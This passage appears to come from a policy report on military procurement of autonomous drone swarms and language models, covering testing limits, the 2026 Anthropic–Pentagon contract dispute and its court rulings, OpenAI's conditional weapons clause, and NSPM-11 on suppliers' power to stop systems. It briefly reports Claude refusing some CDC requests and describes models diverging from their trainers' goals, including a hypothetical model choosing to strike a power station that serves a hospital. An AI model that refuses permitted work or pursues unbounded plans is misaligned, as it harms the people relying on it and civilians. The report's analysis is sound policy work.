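The machine gains freedom only if somebody sets the outcome as its objective. An orchestrator is designed to make this easy. With older weapons, planners had to turn an order such as "keep this strait clear" into targets, routes and times, and in doing so they set limits. If software does that work, the limits have to come from the commander's words or from rules that engineers built in beforehand.

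Suppliers also have some reason to let the machine make the choices that the buyer left to them. When a contest rewards fast attacks and a light operator workload, a system that waits for a person's approval scores lower. A buyer can correct this without going back to detailed specifications. It could ask for a system that destroys launchers within a marked zone for 30 minutes, stops attacking when told to, and attacks nothing if no launcher is there. This requirement still describes outcomes and lets the supplier choose the airframe, radio and computer.

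### Testing at the speed of purchase

Gauntlet II was a serious attempt at the realistic testing that the US directive requires. Soldiers rather than company pilots would fly the drones, under jamming, in scenarios the makers did not fully know in advance. It is harder to tailor a drone to a test like this than to a scripted trial.

The tests include too few flights to show that wrong attacks are rare. Suppose all 120 of a firm's drones attacked once and none hit the wrong object. The true rate of wrong attacks could be as high as 2.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean about 200 wrong attacks from an order of 8,000 drones. The real sample is smaller, because soldiers use some of the 120 for training. A non-deterministic swarm needs even more testing, because engineers have to repeat each scenario to learn how much its behaviour varies.

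The Pentagon wants firms in the third round to revise their systems "in weeks rather than months", and in the fourth it will favour those that keep improving them. Such frequent updates add to the work of testing, because a revision to the target-recognition software could make earlier test results a poor guide to what the drone will do.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses major weapons, to cut its staff by about half, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Gauntlet drone trials continued because a different office, the Test Resource Management Center, runs them. But the cuts left fewer independent experts to ask, for example, whether a trial should include civilian vehicles.

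The Senate committee's draft defence bill proposes a repository of failures and near misses. This could be particularly useful for swarms that combine several companies' drones and software, because one company might otherwise never hear about another's mistakes. The bill would also write senior review into law. That review would normally cover any drone bought through Drone Dominance that selected its own targets, despite the programme's "prototype" label.

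### Speed against firmer requirements

Supporters of fast buying point out how far behind the United States is. According to CDAO's solicitation, the country lacks both the inventory and the doctrine to use large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots. Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS paper that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the Pentagon can't keep up by deliberating. They want the military to "define a simple problem statement and let industry solve it". Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Hegseth drew a similar lesson from Ukraine and thinks the ability to adapt matters more than any one type of drone. A long specification can also lock in technology that becomes outdated, as happened with the F-22's computers.

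The argument for firmer requirements is that some omissions are hard to repair later. If 60,000 drones arrive without a dependable way to abort an attack, the Pentagon may have to modify them one at a time or do without one. Software updates can add a boundary or a timer, but not a missing sensor or a second radio.

The two sides disagree more about how long testing should take than about what a requirement should contain. Rules about recall, lost link and area would add perhaps a page to a solicitation. DIU's call for armed drone boats included operator control and mission abort, but firms in the first sprint had to have a complete system ready for testing within 29 days of selection. The safety review for each warhead and its drone takes about 45 days. Even Bondar and Mande want systematic evaluation after missions, so that the military understands where an autonomous system fails before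 giving it more freedom.

Testing a swarm with emergent behaviour well enough to let it choose its own targets would take much longer. A buyer in a hurry could first field the swarm with an operator designating each target, as Auterion says happened in Florida, and expand its task only as test results came in. The swarm would be less useful in a long communications blackout, but the army would have it sooner.

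The new command could affect these choices because Hegseth wants it to "fuse procurement with operations". The officers who write requirements would then be closer to the troops who use the weapons, which gives them a good reason to ask for a working recall function. But they would also be working toward the deadline of 1 October 2027, which could lead them to postpone trials that check whether a drone correctly holds its fire.

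## Contract terms for general-purpose AI models

Developers sell language models for almost any purpose, unlike drones built for attacks, so the most important terms in a language model contract concern what the buyer may use the model for. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, failed to agree on those terms.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest chronology, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon worked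 under that policy, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

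Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

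The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

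### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers sabotage and adds the words "or otherwise manipulate".

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

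The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second law and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

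The majority decided that a company can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, quotes the ruling as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that, on this reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right, a limit that a supplier states openly in its contract can legally count as interference with the system.

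On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In August, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). At the start of December, the second designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon systems, but Lin's ruling had lifted the wider ban on its use by other agencies.

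### The case for each side

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael added in a four-page memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because an officer planning an attack cannot easily stop to settle whether a particular drone swarm counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" under a company's policy.

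The evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude was much weaker. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The government backed away from its claim of a back door. But this lack of access also meant that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically or see directly whether the Pentagon was obeying them.

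A supplier can still influence the next version of a model through training, and the Pentagon would have to rely on its own tests to catch any unwanted changes. A model's safeguards can also unintentionally obstruct a customer's work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly, although Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

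Anthropic's main argument was that the most advanced AI systems were, in Amodei's words, "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). He told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. He cited the models' "basic unpredictability" and said the company was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). He also accepted that private companies could not go on deciding such questions and wanted Congress to decide them.

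Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. Better test results could resolve the reliability objection but might not resolve this one, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that the restrictions would end when the models improved.

### OpenAI's conditional ban

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The ban in the contract language it published is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*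 said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected.

If the Pentagon wanted a language model to choose targets for a drone swarm that had passed senior review, Anthropic's policy would forbid it regardless of the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI's clause would forbid it only if some rule required human control in that case. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't, because people can meet its human judgment standard during planning.

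What a conditional clause forbids also changes when the policy behind it changes. Without any amendment to the contract, OpenAI's clause would forbid the swarm if a new directive required a person to approve every lethal attack, and would forbid less than it does now if a new directive dropped the human judgment standard. The Pentagon writes the directive, so it can change the limit without OpenAI's agreement.

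OpenAI disputes this last point, saying that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but attaches no date to the words about human control. Other parts of the contract may rule out later changes, but that would preserve the 2023 policy, which does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

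The conditional clause gives OpenAI a remedy, because the company could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI also relies on technical limits that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, and the company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. It also operates its own safety software, and its security-cleared engineers work with the government.

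That argument is convincing for a weapon that loses its link, since a drone cannot consult a data centre through a jammed channel. It is less convincing for decisions made earlier. A cloud model could pick twenty targets and send them to twenty drones before the jamming starts. Each drone would then fly to its assigned target with no language model on board, and no person would have chosen any of the targets. OpenAI's monitoring might detect this use, but running the model in the cloud does not make it physically impossible.

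### NSPM-11 and the power to stop a system

In June the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of the directive, turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. It requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement covers the ability to do these things, even if a company never uses it.

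Another clause requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The clause does not mention usage limits, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets it as aimed at companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products.

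Under these terms, only the chain of command can stop a system. This is an advantage for a weapon because a supplier's outage, change of ownership or political objection should not switch off a ship's defences during a missile attack. An enemy who hacked the supplier could also misuse any remote switch the supplier held.

The drawback is that nobody outside the government can intervene when officials are slow to act. If a supplier learned from another customer that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected model, but it could not withdraw the faulty one. Protection would then depend on officials reading the warning, believing it and being willing to go without the system for a while. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight mechanism to enforce its rules on civil liberties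 and unlawful surveillance, and leaves that burden to commanders and agency heads.

Anthropic's deployed models already met the first clause, since the company could not access them. OpenAI's arrangement fits less easily, because if its safety software can block a request, the company has a power that the memorandum tells agencies to eliminate unless the government has approved it. OpenAI described its terms three months before the memorandum, and it is not publicly known whether the two sides have changed them since.

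### Why a language model differs from a munition

Harpy's crew can list the radar signals that it will attack, but nobody can write a comparable list for a language model, because its goals come partly from general training and partly from users' instructions. Lin's order records as undisputed that such models can diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Both sides based their arguments on the fact that nobody fully understands the model. Anthropic wanted to restrict its uses, and Michael did not want to depend on a supplier who might have hidden something in it.

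A model can also plan to use methods that no requirement lists. Suppose a commander asks a model to keep the radars along a strait from tracking friendly aircraft until dawn, and gives it access to drones, jammers and the software that assigns them. The model might propose jamming, decoys, or an attack on the power station that supplies both the radars and a hospital. Each drone could stay within its own specification while carrying out a plan that nobody considered when writing the specifications.

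An "any lawful use" term neither requires nor prevents this kind of open-ended optimization. The law of war restricts whom and what a force may attack, but does not set an area or a duration for the task. Anthropic's ban would not limit the planning either if a person approved each attack. As with drones trained by reward, a buyer who wants a bounded task has to add limits outside the model, such as separate software that rejects any order to strike an unlisted target or to attack after a set time.

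### What is known about models and targets

NOTUS reports that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the 2026 war with Iran, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. No public evidence shows that a general-purpose language model has selected and attacked a target without a person's approval. In late February, Amodei said he knew of no user who had encountered Anthropic's two restrictions, but his knowledge is limited because the company does not have access to military prompts.

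A person's approval may not involve much judgment at that pace. A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. A single team working around the clock would have little more time for each than the Patriot crew had in 2003, while twenty teams would have almost half an hour. Neither the number of reviewers nor the share of suggestions they rejected is public, and "orchestrate" could mean anything from proposing targets to scheduling aircraft.

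Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike brought scrutiny of the military's use of AI, but public accounts do not establish whether a language model handled that target. If one did, a rule requiring human approval would not have been enough, because the reviewer might have relied on the same label.

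The Pentagon's prize for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for many vehicles could give language models a more direct role. Contracts and classified rules that outsiders cannot read would determine whether the models only translate the commander's words or also assign targets.
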